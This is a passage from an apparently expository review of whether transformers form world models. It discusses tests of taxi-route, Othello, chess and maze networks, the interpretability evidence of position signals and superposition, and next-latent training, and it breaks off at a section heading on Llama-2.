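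In their causal experiment, they took 100 pairs of boards with different best moves and replaced the activations for one board with those for the other, at the point where the answer begins. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. Replacements at layers 13, 17 and 21 did not change its behaviour. This need not conflict with the chess results, because the experiment locates the model's decision, whereas the chess edits changed the board on which a decision depended. They replaced the activations at only one place in the text, so information about the board may still have been stored with earlier words in the middle layers. By layer 25, the replacement may have carried over a move that the model had already chosen.

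In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate illegal chess positions. The models rejected between 44.2% and 96.0% of these positions, but they also often rejected legal positions without pawns that the researchers had rotated by 180 degrees. A high rejection rate may therefore partly reflect how unfamiliar a position looks, so such tests need unusual legal positions as well as illegal ones.

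## Manhattan taxi routes: the map implied by the model's behaviour

A network's outputs show which sequences it treats alike, as well as whether each move is legal. If two taxi routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, the network should allow the same turns after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built tests on this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. The tests need no probes or access to activations, and they applied them mainly to networks trained on routes through Manhattan.

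### States defined by what can follow

In a finite automaton, or finite-state machine, a fixed rule gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. For a taxi ride, the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination, and the symbols are eight compass directions and an end marker. The symbol "north" moves the taxi to another intersection, or is illegal if no street leads north from the current one. The end marker is legal only at the destination.

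Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, states that a finite automaton can describe the legal sequences if and only if this relation sorts all sequences into finitely many groups, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per group. In that automaton, sequences that lead to the same state allow the same continuations, and for any two different states, at least one continuation is legal from only one of them.

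Researchers can therefore compare a network's states with the true ones by looking only at which continuations the network allows, even if the network doesn't contain an automaton. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats automata as a precedent for how language models might reuse states, not as a description of their internal structure.

### Why legal next moves are a weak test

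Vafa and colleagues count an automaton as recovered if the network allows exactly the legal continuations of every legal sequence. This is stricter than soundness in the chess study, under which a network can leave out legal moves. They prove that a network meets the stricter standard if and only if it identifies exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. A perfect score on next moves would therefore show that the network has recovered the automaton, but a nearly perfect score may be very weak evidence of recovery.

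Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. A column is a legal move unless it is full, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. Now take a "model" that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7. Whenever no column is full, all its predictions are legal. With n rows, each column can hold from 0 to n discs, so the share of states without a full column is

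(n / (n + 1))⁷

With the usual six rows this is 34%, but with 1,000 rows it is 99.3%, a nearly perfect score for a model that has no information about the board.

The legal next moves rarely distinguish two boards here, because most pairs differ only in what becomes possible much later. Suppose column 1 has one free space on one board and two on another, and all the other columns have plenty of room. Both boards allow the same seven next moves, but only the second allows two more discs in column 1. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues illustrate, the shortest continuation that separates them has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not separate them.

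### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues focus on the continuations that separate two states. For states q₁ and q₂, the boundary contains each continuation that is legal from q₁ but becomes illegal from q₂ at its very last step. In the example above, two discs in column 1 belong to the boundary between the second board and the first. The network has a boundary of its own, made up of the continuations that it accepts after one sequence but rejects, at the last step, after the other. If the sequences s₁ and s₂ lead to q₁ and q₂, two scores compare the boundaries:

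recall = share of the true boundary that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂

precision = share of the network's boundary that is really legal from q₁ but not from q₂

The distinction test applies both scores to pairs of different states. The compression test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state, so the true boundary between them is empty. Any distinction the network makes between the two sequences is an error, so a pair scores 1 if the network makes none and 0 otherwise.

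Both tests are necessary. The uniform Connect-4 model treats all sequences alike, so it passes every compression test, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. A network that treated every sequence as unique would pass the distinction test but fail the compression test.

Neural networks give every symbol some probability, so the tests need a threshold below which a symbol counts as rejected. Vafa and colleagues set it at 1%. They can't check every continuation, so for the compression test they sample 30 complete continuations after the first sequence and check whether each step also passes the threshold after the second sequence. If any step fails, the pair scores 0.

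This makes the compression test much stricter than its scores suggest. If each continuation has 40 steps, a pair has to pass 1,200 checks. If failures were independent, a failure rate of about one step in 1,700 would lower the score to 0.5. Some failures may also be trivial, since a turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement.

### Three networks trained on taxi routes

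The data came from New York taxi rides in early 2014. Vafa and colleagues kept the pickup and dropoff points of rides within Manhattan and placed them on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Because each combination of intersection and destination is a separate state, the automaton has about 21 million states. The records did not include the routes, so the researchers generated them in three ways:

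- The shortest route between the two points, which gave 2.9 million training sequences.
- Shortest routes after randomly lengthening some streets, as traffic might, which gave 31 million.
- Random walks through the streets, which gave 91 million.

Each sequence lists the origin, the destination and then the turns. The networks used the design of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The network for shortest routes had 89.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the other two had 1.5 billion each.

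For new pairs of origin and destination, between 96% and 99% of each network's routes are valid. The first network finds the true shortest route 97% of the time. All three networks' top predictions for the next turn are almost always legal, and a linear probe on the last layer usually identifies the current intersection.

| Training routes | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
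|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network passes every compression test when the continuations are only one turn long, but its score falls to 0.50 when they run to the end of the ride. The Connect-4 example illustrates the same weakness of next-move tests.

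The low distinction scores of the first two networks are less informative. A navigation app with a perfect map would also do badly on recall, because it would reject every legal detour, and the true boundary is full of them. This explanation fits their compression scores less well, since such an app would always give the same directions from the same place. However, according to the paper's appendix, the test routes come from random walks, and these two networks saw nothing like them in training. The random-walk network gives the fairest test because its training data contained all kinds of legal turns.

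Even for that network, the result depends heavily on the threshold. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests on smaller samples with other values:

| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that no threshold makes the network coherent, which is true if coherence requires a perfect map. But a score of 0.79 with almost perfect distinction is very different from 0.50, and the theory gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 1% to one of 0.01%.

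Beckmann and colleagues remeasured the compression scores and got nearly the same values (0.101, 0.054 and 0.524). They also kept the pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination. The random-walk network's score fell from 0.983 for the nearest destinations to 0.167 for the farthest, although the correct intersection could be read from its activations after both routes in nearly every case. A low score may therefore reflect errors later in the ride rather than a failure to encode that the two routes had reached the same place.

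### Drawing the network's map

To show what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. They generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fitted streets to them:

1. Place the 4,580 intersections at their true locations, without any streets.
2. Follow each route turn by turn. Where a real street leaves in the stated direction, add that street to the map.
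3. Where there is none, add a false street in that direction. Choose its far end, within half a mile, so that the rest of the route can continue for as long as possible.
4. Allow only one street per direction and at most four streets out of each intersection. Give up on any route that still doesn't fit.

The procedure favours the network, because it adds a false street only when a route requires one. The map for the random-walk network still contained many impossible streets. Some had a label such as "northwest" but led east, and others would have needed flyovers across several blocks. The procedure also failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. With looser limits (eight streets per intersection and a maximum length of one mile), it still failed on 1,323.

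The researchers tested whether the network might have the right map but occasionally output a wrong turn. They took valid routes and changed the label of a random turn in 20% of them, to match the network's share of invalid routes. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was, so random errors of this kind can't explain the network's map.

The control doesn't rule out Beckmann and colleagues' explanation that the network has the right map but loses track of where the taxi is. In the control, the turns after a mislabelled one still belong to the real route, so the best false street usually ends at the next real intersection, close by. If a network continues as though the taxi were somewhere else, its later turns fit another part of the city, and the procedure has to draw a long street to a place where those turns are possible. The control and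 such a network could therefore produce very different maps even with the same number of errors.

The map also looks worse as more routes are added, because false streets accumulate while the number of real streets is fixed. The share of valid routes fell from over 95% to between 65% and 80% on random pairs of intersections, which are harder than those in the training data. To address this, Vafa and colleagues drew new maps from pairs like those in training, and the results looked similarly incoherent. But they used 50,000 routes for these maps, so even an error rate of 4% would give 2,000 faulty routes, more than the roughly 1,300 behind the original random-walk map.

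MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) presented the result to the public as a finding about generative AI in general, and reported that the model had not formed an accurate internal map. The reconstructed map is good evidence that the network's routes don't fit any single plausible city, but it summarises behaviour, and several internal faults could produce the same map.

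### Detours

A driver with a reliable map can find another route when a street is closed. Vafa and colleagues let each network choose its own turns but sometimes replaced its choice with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The replacement was either random or the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives the share of routes that were valid with the second, harder kind of replacement.

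| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

In the first row, almost every route with a detour seems to have failed. Shortest routes in the data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 32% of routes should contain at least one. The share of valid routes fell by 33 percentage points.

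These networks were trained on routes that never left the best path, so they had no examples of recovery to learn from. The failure still counts against them, because a planner that worked out its route from the current intersection wouldn't need such examples. The random-walk network was trained on routes with plenty of wandering, and it handles detours on half of all turns. When random replacements affected 75% of turns, 74% of its routes were valid.

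Vafa and colleagues note that the network with the best scores on their tests is also the most robust to detours, and they take this as support for the tests. This support is weak because there are only three networks, which also differ in training data and size.

### Longer training and other objectives

The random-walk network's problems came partly from stopping its training early. It was trained on each route only once, and Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving at that point. They trained new networks for six passes over the same routes. They also compared ordinary next-turn prediction with three methods that add another training task. Two of these, MTP and JTP, train the network to predict several turns ahead, while the third, NextLat, trains it to predict its own next internal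 state from the current state and the next turn.

| Training method | Valid routes | Compression | Valid with random detours on 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| MTP | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The reconstructed maps still had false streets, but in NextLat's maps these were sparse and mostly local. So ordinary training on this data can produce a considerably more coherent network than the original.

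The table also shows that the compression test doesn't simply measure the ability to recover from a detour. JTP has half the compression score of next-turn prediction but handles detours slightly better, and MTP has about the same compression score but handles them much better.

Training a network to predict further ahead can also create errors. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a tiny model with two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data. C and D both lead to E, so training made the model represent them more similarly. The model compresses too much when it merges places that have the same onward routes but are reached by different streets. Zhong and colleagues add a penalty that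 ties each prediction to the internal state the network later reaches, and report more legal routes, better compression and more robustness to disturbances.

### Othello: championship games and random games

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello-GPT networks from the 2022 study. To pass the compression test, a network should allow the same continuations after two move orders that lead to the same board.

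| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% of moves replaced at random | Valid games, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% |

The random-game network's result is the strongest behavioural evidence in the paper for a world model. A score of 0.98 means that for nearly every board tested, 30 sampled continuations could run to the end of the game without a disagreement. The tested boards come mostly from the opening, because the researchers looked for boards that occurred in at least two of 1,000 random games, and random games soon diverge, but the continuations cover the rest of the game. The result also shows that the compression test isn't too strict for a trained transformer to do well on.

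The championship network fails every compression test. Like the shortest-route networks, it was trained on good choices, so it gives many legal moves a low probability, and random games lead it to unfamiliar boards. A tendency to avoid bad moves can't explain its detour results, though, because its games became illegal when moves were replaced. With no moves replaced, all its games were valid, even though its top prediction is illegal about 5% of the time on new games. This is probably because a network that always plays its top move from the same starting position plays the same game every time.

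A follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether networks use the Othello board when they learn something new. The researchers assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks further on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello did this no more consistently than an untrained one (0.70 against 0.71). It was also worse at separating different boards (0.62 against 0.84).

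The networks tended to group boards that have the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but had the correct set of legal moves. This shows the Connect-4 problem in a real network, where errors that don't affect the next move can remain after training. The result doesn't contradict the random-game network's compression and distinction scores, because a network may track the full board to predict moves and still rely on a simpler feature when it learns a new task from a few examples.

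### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 1" and "B is in seat 2" leave only the order A, B, C. So do "B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3". After either pair, a model should accept "A is two seats away from C" and reject "A is next to C". The researchers couldn't see these models' probabilities, so they asked them whether each new statement was possible and let them reason in writing before answering. Each test used five new statements instead of 30 sampled continuations.

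| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

The paper's main text gives 40% as an upper limit for compression, but the larger Qwen model exceeds it.

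GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, yet it treated equivalent sets of statements differently in about four cases out of five. As before, one disagreement is enough to fail a case. If its errors were independent, an error rate of about 16% would produce its score of 0.21, and that rate is still high for puzzles with only six possible arrangements. Solving a complete puzzle requires finding one correct arrangement, whereas the compression test often requires a model to account for several possible ones.

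All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones, and published results for the compression test on newer models are hard to find. The closest later evidence is *RiddleBench* (2025), in which seating puzzles were a weak point for every model tested. A common error was to place the first few people correctly and then break an early condition when placing someone later, so each placement could look reasonable even though the full arrangement was impossible. However, *RiddleBench* tested finished answers and did not check whether equivalent descriptions lead to the same conclusions. Its models are also out of date.

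## Manhattan taxi routes: the map decoded from inside the model

Vafa and colleagues got an impossible street map from the random-walk network's routes. To find out why, Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the same network, which has 48 layers and represents each step of a ride as 1,600 numbers. They conclude that its internal map is highly faithful and that its illegal turns come mainly from errors about where the taxi is on that map.

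### Reading the taxi's position

To find out how the network represents an intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged its activations over many visits there and subtracted the overall average. This gives one direction in activation space for each intersection. They decoded new rides by picking the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. Because this readout only compares activations with averages, it can do little to compute the position itself. At layer 18 it was right 99.7% of the time, slightly more often than a trained linear probe (98.1%). For 99.6% of the intersections in the test rides, it was right on at least 90% of visits.

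The directions also reflect the layout of the city. A linear readout fitted to 80% of the intersections explained 98.8% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of the rest, compared with roughly half for an untrained network. The study does not show that the network uses these coordinates.

The network seems to update a running position instead of adding up all the moves at every step. Erasing position information from the activations for earlier moves cut accuracy for the current position from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping that information for just the last six moves brought accuracy back to 91.7%. This resembles Maar's account of Othello-GPT, in which attention heads copy the colours of discs from earlier, partly computed boards.

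### Streets link one decoded state to the next

The readout always returns a real intersection, so a decoded ride can be inconsistent only in how successive positions connect. After the move "north", for example, the new position must be the intersection that the street going north leads to. Checking this on ordinary rides adds little to the accuracy figures. If each position is right 99.7% of the time, at least 99.4% of successive pairs must be right, and those pairs will follow real streets even if the network works out every position separately. Beckmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the network itself connects one intersection to the next.

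Their steering test has four steps:

1. Give the network an origin, a destination, a slot for the current position and one move. Replace the activations for the first three items with averages over many rides, so that they don't describe any particular route.
2. Add the direction for a chosen intersection to the position slot.
3. Let the network process the move normally.
4. Measure which intersection's direction grows most in the activations for that move.

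The correct next intersection had the largest increase for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested, and one of the five largest among 4,516 candidates for 93.3%. The network could not have taken the answer from a previous route, so it must have combined the current intersection with the move.

The other test uses ordinary rides. For each of the eight compass directions, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict which intersection a move in that direction would reach. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right for 89.2% of legal moves, including moves the taxi didn't take. With shuffled answers, they were right 0.03% of the time. The probes could not have memorised the streets at the omitted intersections, but they may have benefited from the regular street grid. A useful baseline would be to guess the nearest intersection in the stated direction, which is often right on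 a grid.

Failing the steering test is weak evidence that a street is missing from the network's map, because the test gives the network only one previous position, while on a real ride it uses many. In a smaller network that Beckmann and colleagues trained, the share of streets with the right answer in the top five on the steering test fell from 59% to 32% during later training, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. They therefore treat success on the steering test as good evidence of a street, but prefer the probes for comparing networks.

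Legal moves are easier to decode than streets because decoding them requires only the set of exits from each intersection, not where each exit leads. The researchers applied the network's final output step directly to each intersection's average activations and counted a move as legal if its probability exceeded 1%. This gave exactly the right set of moves for 99.4% of intersections.

### Moving the taxi and turning the compass

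To test whether the network uses the decoded position, Beckmann and colleagues "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections that are both one move from the same destination but need different moves to reach it. Suppose the destination is east of the first and north of the second. The prompt takes the taxi to the first intersection, so the correct next move is east. They then subtract the activation direction for the first intersection at layer 11 and add the one for the second. If the network now predicts north, it has used the edited position.

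The edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94.0% of the 4,202 testable intersections. In a comparison on 200 scenes, it worked 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% for edits towards random intersections and 0% with no edit. A single edit is enough here, whereas Othello-GPT partly undid such changes. This is probably because these prompts contain only one move, so later layers have little earlier information from which to recover the old position. The result therefore doesn't show that a single edit would work in the middle of a long ride.

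To reach its destination, the taxi needs a direction as well as the legal moves. The researchers found a separate representation of this direction, which they call a goal compass. They sorted the activations into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination and combined the group averages into two axes of a plane. The angle of the current activations in that plane estimates the true bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction for 12 moves, the taxi travelled that way, also with a median error of 18.1°.

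With the compass removed, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing two random axes had almost no effect. The network therefore uses partly separate information to stay on the streets and to choose which street to take.

Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. Shifting the activations along it shortened the average completed route from 3.7 to 1.3 times the length of the shortest path, although slightly fewer rides reached the destination. The network's long routes are therefore weak evidence about its map, because it learned to wander from its training routes and can produce much more direct ones.

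### How a wrong intersection takes over

The network represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of only 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation among those directions lies in 244 dimensions. The directions therefore overlap, which is called superposition. On average, an intersection's direction is 48.1° from its nearest neighbour's, whereas fully separate directions would be 90° apart.

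A short calculation shows why this matters. Let w be the strength of the signal for the true intersection, and let θ be the angle between its direction and that of another intersection. Because of the overlap, the true signal also gives the other intersection a score of w cos θ. Random disturbances in the activations, or noise, make the wrong intersection win if they raise its score relative to the true one's by more than

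w(1 − cos θ)

Beckmann and colleagues restore a weakened signal by setting its strength to 509. At that strength, noise must give the nearest neighbour a lead of about 170 to promote it, and an unrelated intersection, at 90°, a lead of 509. In the most severe failures the median strength is 171, so a lead of about 170 is enough to promote an unrelated intersection. A disturbance that could barely promote the nearest neighbour on a healthy ride can then promote almost any intersection.

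The signal becomes this weak on rides like those behind the reconstructed map:

1. The researchers pick the origin and destination at random, which puts them a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data.
2. The taxi wanders, as in training, and after 60 moves it may still be 20 or more from its destination. Only 0.1% of positions on ordinary rides are this late and this far away, compared with 5.4% on the random pairs.
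3. The signal for the true intersection drops sharply. It normally weakens with distance from the destination but strengthens as the ride goes on. In this unfamiliar combination the strengthening fails, while noise continues to grow.
4. Another intersection's direction becomes active, and later layers raise the probability of the moves that are legal there.
5. If the true intersection has no street in the chosen direction, the move is illegal.

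These late and distant positions account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The network reached its destination on 81% of the random pairs and made an illegal move on only 8.5% of rides. More than half of the unsuccessful rides therefore contained no illegal moves.

The activations just before an illegal move differ from one illegal move to another. The last column of the table shows what share of the probability of illegal moves disappeared when the researchers removed the noise but kept the signal for the true intersection.

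| Activations before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection that overlaps with the true one is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others are also active | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| The network has begun to favour stopping, and noise is high | 16% | 74% |

Most of the remaining cases were unlucky draws, in which illegal moves had less than 0.1% probability altogether.

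In about a quarter of the illegal moves (the second row), the decoded position is correct, yet removing the traces of other intersections prevents most of the error. A readout that reports only the strongest answer would miss this cause. Chess networks that make illegal moves when the decoded board is correct may have the same problem, with a weaker trace of another piece affecting the move.

The researchers also produced such errors on purpose. At 400 positions late in rides that were going well, they shifted the activations towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. With the strongest shift, the top move became illegal in 48% of cases, and all of those moves were legal at the wrong intersection. This comes close to meeting Harding's criteria, because the content of a false representation explains the mistake.

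### Errors that legal moves hide

Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and averaged the directions in each group. For 91% of intersections, the closest average was their own group's. The researchers call this arrangement affordance packing, because an affordance is an action that a situation allows. The directions follow legal moves more closely than they follow distance on the map.

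This limits the damage from a mistaken position. Suppose the taxi is at a crossing with exits north and east, and the network confuses that crossing with another two miles away that has the same exits. A move in either direction will still be legal. In the mildest errors, the true and mistaken intersections typically had the same legal moves. Overall, the wrong intersection was strongest at 1.5% of steps on the random-pair rides, and in 68% of these cases the correct one was strongest again within five moves.

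A test that checks only whether moves are legal therefore misses many position errors, as in the Connect-4 example. The follow-up study by Vafa and others treated such grouping as a sign that networks don't capture the full state, but the taxi network has both this grouping and a separate, readable direction for nearly every intersection.

Learning the legal moves before learning to tell individual intersections apart is enough to explain the grouping, so it probably didn't arise as a protection against errors, though that protection may be a useful side effect. After 3,000 training steps, the researchers could read the exact set of legal moves from the smaller network for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections. The grouping was close to its strongest at that point, and it loosened slightly as the network learned to tell individual intersections apart.

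Position errors also show that an impossible decoded state can be evidence of an error without identifying the kind of mechanism that caused it. If the decoded position jumps across the city and returns one move later, the decoded ride contains two steps that no street allows. Earlier, we treated such states as a sign that separate local rules were producing the answer. In this network, they come from interference between directions on an otherwise accurate map.

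### Strengthening the position signal

Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which had failed because the network didn't allow the same continuations after both routes. In every pair, including the failures, both routes decoded to the correct shared intersection. The disagreement arose later in the ride. About 28% of the continuations the network generated for this test contained an illegal move. The failures therefore show that the network can't reliably continue both routes, not that it places them at different intersections.

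Detours cause similar trouble. The least likely legal turn usually leads away from the destination, so repeatedly forcing it leaves the taxi far from its goal late in the ride. A forced turn doesn't weaken the position signal more than a turn the network generates itself.

If a weak signal causes these failures, strengthening it should reduce them. The researchers added the correct intersection's direction to the activations at layer 11 after every move and repeated the tests.

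| Test | Original network | With a stronger position signal | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Rides that succeed despite detours on 75% of turns | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The repair is partial, especially for detours and compression. Some of the remaining failures may have other causes, such as stopping in the wrong place, which ended about 11% of the detour rides. Strengthening the signal at one layer also doesn't remove the noise, so some interference may remain.

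The researchers also give the network help it wouldn't normally have by calculating the true position from the moves and adding it to the network's internal state. This strengthens the correct position when the network already represents it weakly, and supplies it when a wrong intersection has replaced it. The gains show that later layers can use a correct position well, but not that the network could have recovered that position by itself.

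### Networks trained on shortest paths

The favourable results apply to networks trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on the two networks that learned from shortest paths and got much worse results, even though they decoded each network on the kind of route it was trained on.

| Training routes | Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | Teleportation works in most scenes | Next intersection decoded by street probes | Median error when steering the compass |
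|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° |
| Shortest, with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° |

The low figures in the first column seem to contradict the earlier probe results, which identified the current intersection 91% to 92% of the time. Part of the difference is that Vafa and colleagues report the share of steps at which the probe is right, whereas Beckmann and colleagues report the share of intersections that pass a 90% threshold. A readout that was right on 85% of visits to every intersection would score 85% on the earlier measure and zero on the later one.

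The readouts also differ. A trained probe can pick out small differences between intersections that averaging blurs. On the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues' own trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But the averages were better for moving the taxi. Edits using them worked in 35.5% of scenes, compared with 20.5% for edits using the probe's directions and 2.5% without an edit. The activations thus contain enough information to identify most positions, but the directions that identify them best are less effective than the averages at changing the network's behaviour.

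So the earlier criticism is more convincing for these two networks. They represent compass directions in a usable form, but there is little evidence that they have a street map to use them with. They may still represent positions in a form that one direction per intersection doesn't capture, perhaps a form that depends on the route taken so far.

*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of such a difference in small networks that navigate 4×4 grids. The places had new names in every example, so the networks had to work out each map from the route in the input. One network learned to continue random walks, and another learned to find shortest paths after seeing a route that visited every place. The researchers erased the activations for all past direction words from a chosen layer onward.

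The random-walk network completed loops of four or more moves perfectly when erasure began at layer 8 or later, but almost always failed when erasure began in the early layers. By layer 8, it had apparently combined the directions into a position it could use without them. The shortest-path network depended on the direction words through all 12 of its layers. Further training with random walks as input helped it on new grids but did not remove this dependence. The two networks also had different tasks, so their training routes may not explain the whole difference. In its last layers, the random-walk network grouped places by their available moves, much as the taxi network does.

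### Whether the map is genuine

The random-walk taxi network has a world model in the sense of an internal structure that matches the domain and guides the output. The intersections and most of the streets can be decoded from its activations, and moving the taxi on this internal map changes the next turn as it should. The network does not have a world model if that also requires following the rules in every legal situation. Vafa and colleagues define recovery of the street map by the sequences a network allows, so evidence about activations cannot overturn their finding that this network has not recovered it. The internal evidence does change the explanation for the network's errors, from a map with impossible streets to a mostly correct map on which the network sometimes misplaces the taxi.

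The network confuses intersections because their directions overlap, and that overlap is part of how it stores the map. The fault therefore lies partly in the map's storage, as well as in the process that finds the taxi on it. The first meaning is attractive because a person who gets lost with a good map still has a good map. That comparison is too generous to the network in this respect, since two corners on a printed map don't become easier to confuse when the driver is late and far from the destination.

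The link between position errors and the false streets in the reconstructed map is also still indirect. Position errors can account for illegal turns, but the false streets depend on everything the network does after such a turn. Redrawing the map from rides with a strengthened position signal would show how many of the false streets disappear.

### Mazes supplied in the input

A taxi network has to store one city in its parameters, whereas a maze-solving network receives a new map with each input. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained networks on text listing the open connections between neighbouring cells, followed by a start, a target and the path between them. Their two best networks solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. Attention heads in the first layer gathered information about the two cells in each connection into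 the activations for the semicolon after it.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections. One network had a single feature per connection. The other combined a feature for the specific connection with a general one that appeared at every semicolon. This combination may explain why earlier edits with linear probes had failed on networks of this type. Switching on a connection's feature often made the network plan a path as if that connection were open, but switching a feature off was less effective.

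These edits also create mazes unlike those in training. The training mazes had no loops, but adding a connection to a maze where every cell is already reachable creates one. As with the unreachable Othello boards, a network can use a kind of state that never appeared in its training data.

One of the two networks failed when the input listed more connections than it had seen in training. This was partly because, as with the long chess games, training had never adjusted its parameters for later positions in the sequence. Yet when the researchers added an extra connection by editing the activations, the network followed the altered maze in 35% of cases. As in the taxi network, later layers could sometimes use a state that the network failed to build from an unfamiliar input.

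### Training the network to predict its next state

The street tests check whether a position and a move determine the next position. Next-latent prediction, the training method that Teoh and colleagues call NextLat, rewards a similar kind of consistency. Let hₜ be the network's final-layer activations after step t, and let xₜ₊₁ be the next move. A small additional network p makes the prediction

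ĥₜ₊₁ = p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Training reduces both the difference between this prediction and the main network's actual activations hₜ₊₁ and the usual error in predicting moves. The small network receives only the latest state and the move, so the main network has to store in hₜ whatever the next state depends on. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because attention can always use earlier moves directly. After training, the main network works without the small one.

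Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, hₜ contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. hₜ gives the probabilities for the next move, and hₜ and each possible move together give hₜ₊₁, so repeating these steps gives the probabilities of whole continuations. The proof doesn't guarantee a compact map, since a complete copy of the move list would also contain this information. In practice, the activations did become more compact, using about 53 dimensions by one measure, compared with 160 under ordinary training. But MTP, which trains the network to predict several moves ahead, reached 58 dimensions without improving the compression score.

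Beckmann and colleagues examined the released networks and found that NextLat mainly improves how the links between intersections are represented. Their street probes were right 94.8% of the time with NextLat and 81.9% with ordinary training, while position could be read almost perfectly from both networks. On rides between random pairs of intersections, the most strongly decoded intersection was wrong at 0.24% of steps with NextLat and 0.56% with ordinary training.

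The behavioural gains were smaller. Beckmann and colleagues measured compression scores of 0.556 with NextLat and 0.523 without it, a narrower gap than Teoh and colleagues reported. The ordinary network confuses intersections only about a third as often as the original, larger taxi network, yet their compression scores are almost identical. A network can therefore get much better at tracking the taxi with hardly any change in its compression score.

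## Coordinates and forces: decoded quantities checked against geography and physics

The taxi network's decoded position was always one of a few thousand intersections, so it was either right or wrong. Because latitudes, dates and forces are continuous, a decoded value is almost never exactly right. The constraints on these quantities are equations, such as those for the geometry of a globe or the law of gravity, and a set of decoded values can satisfy them more or less closely.

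### Places and dates in Llama-2

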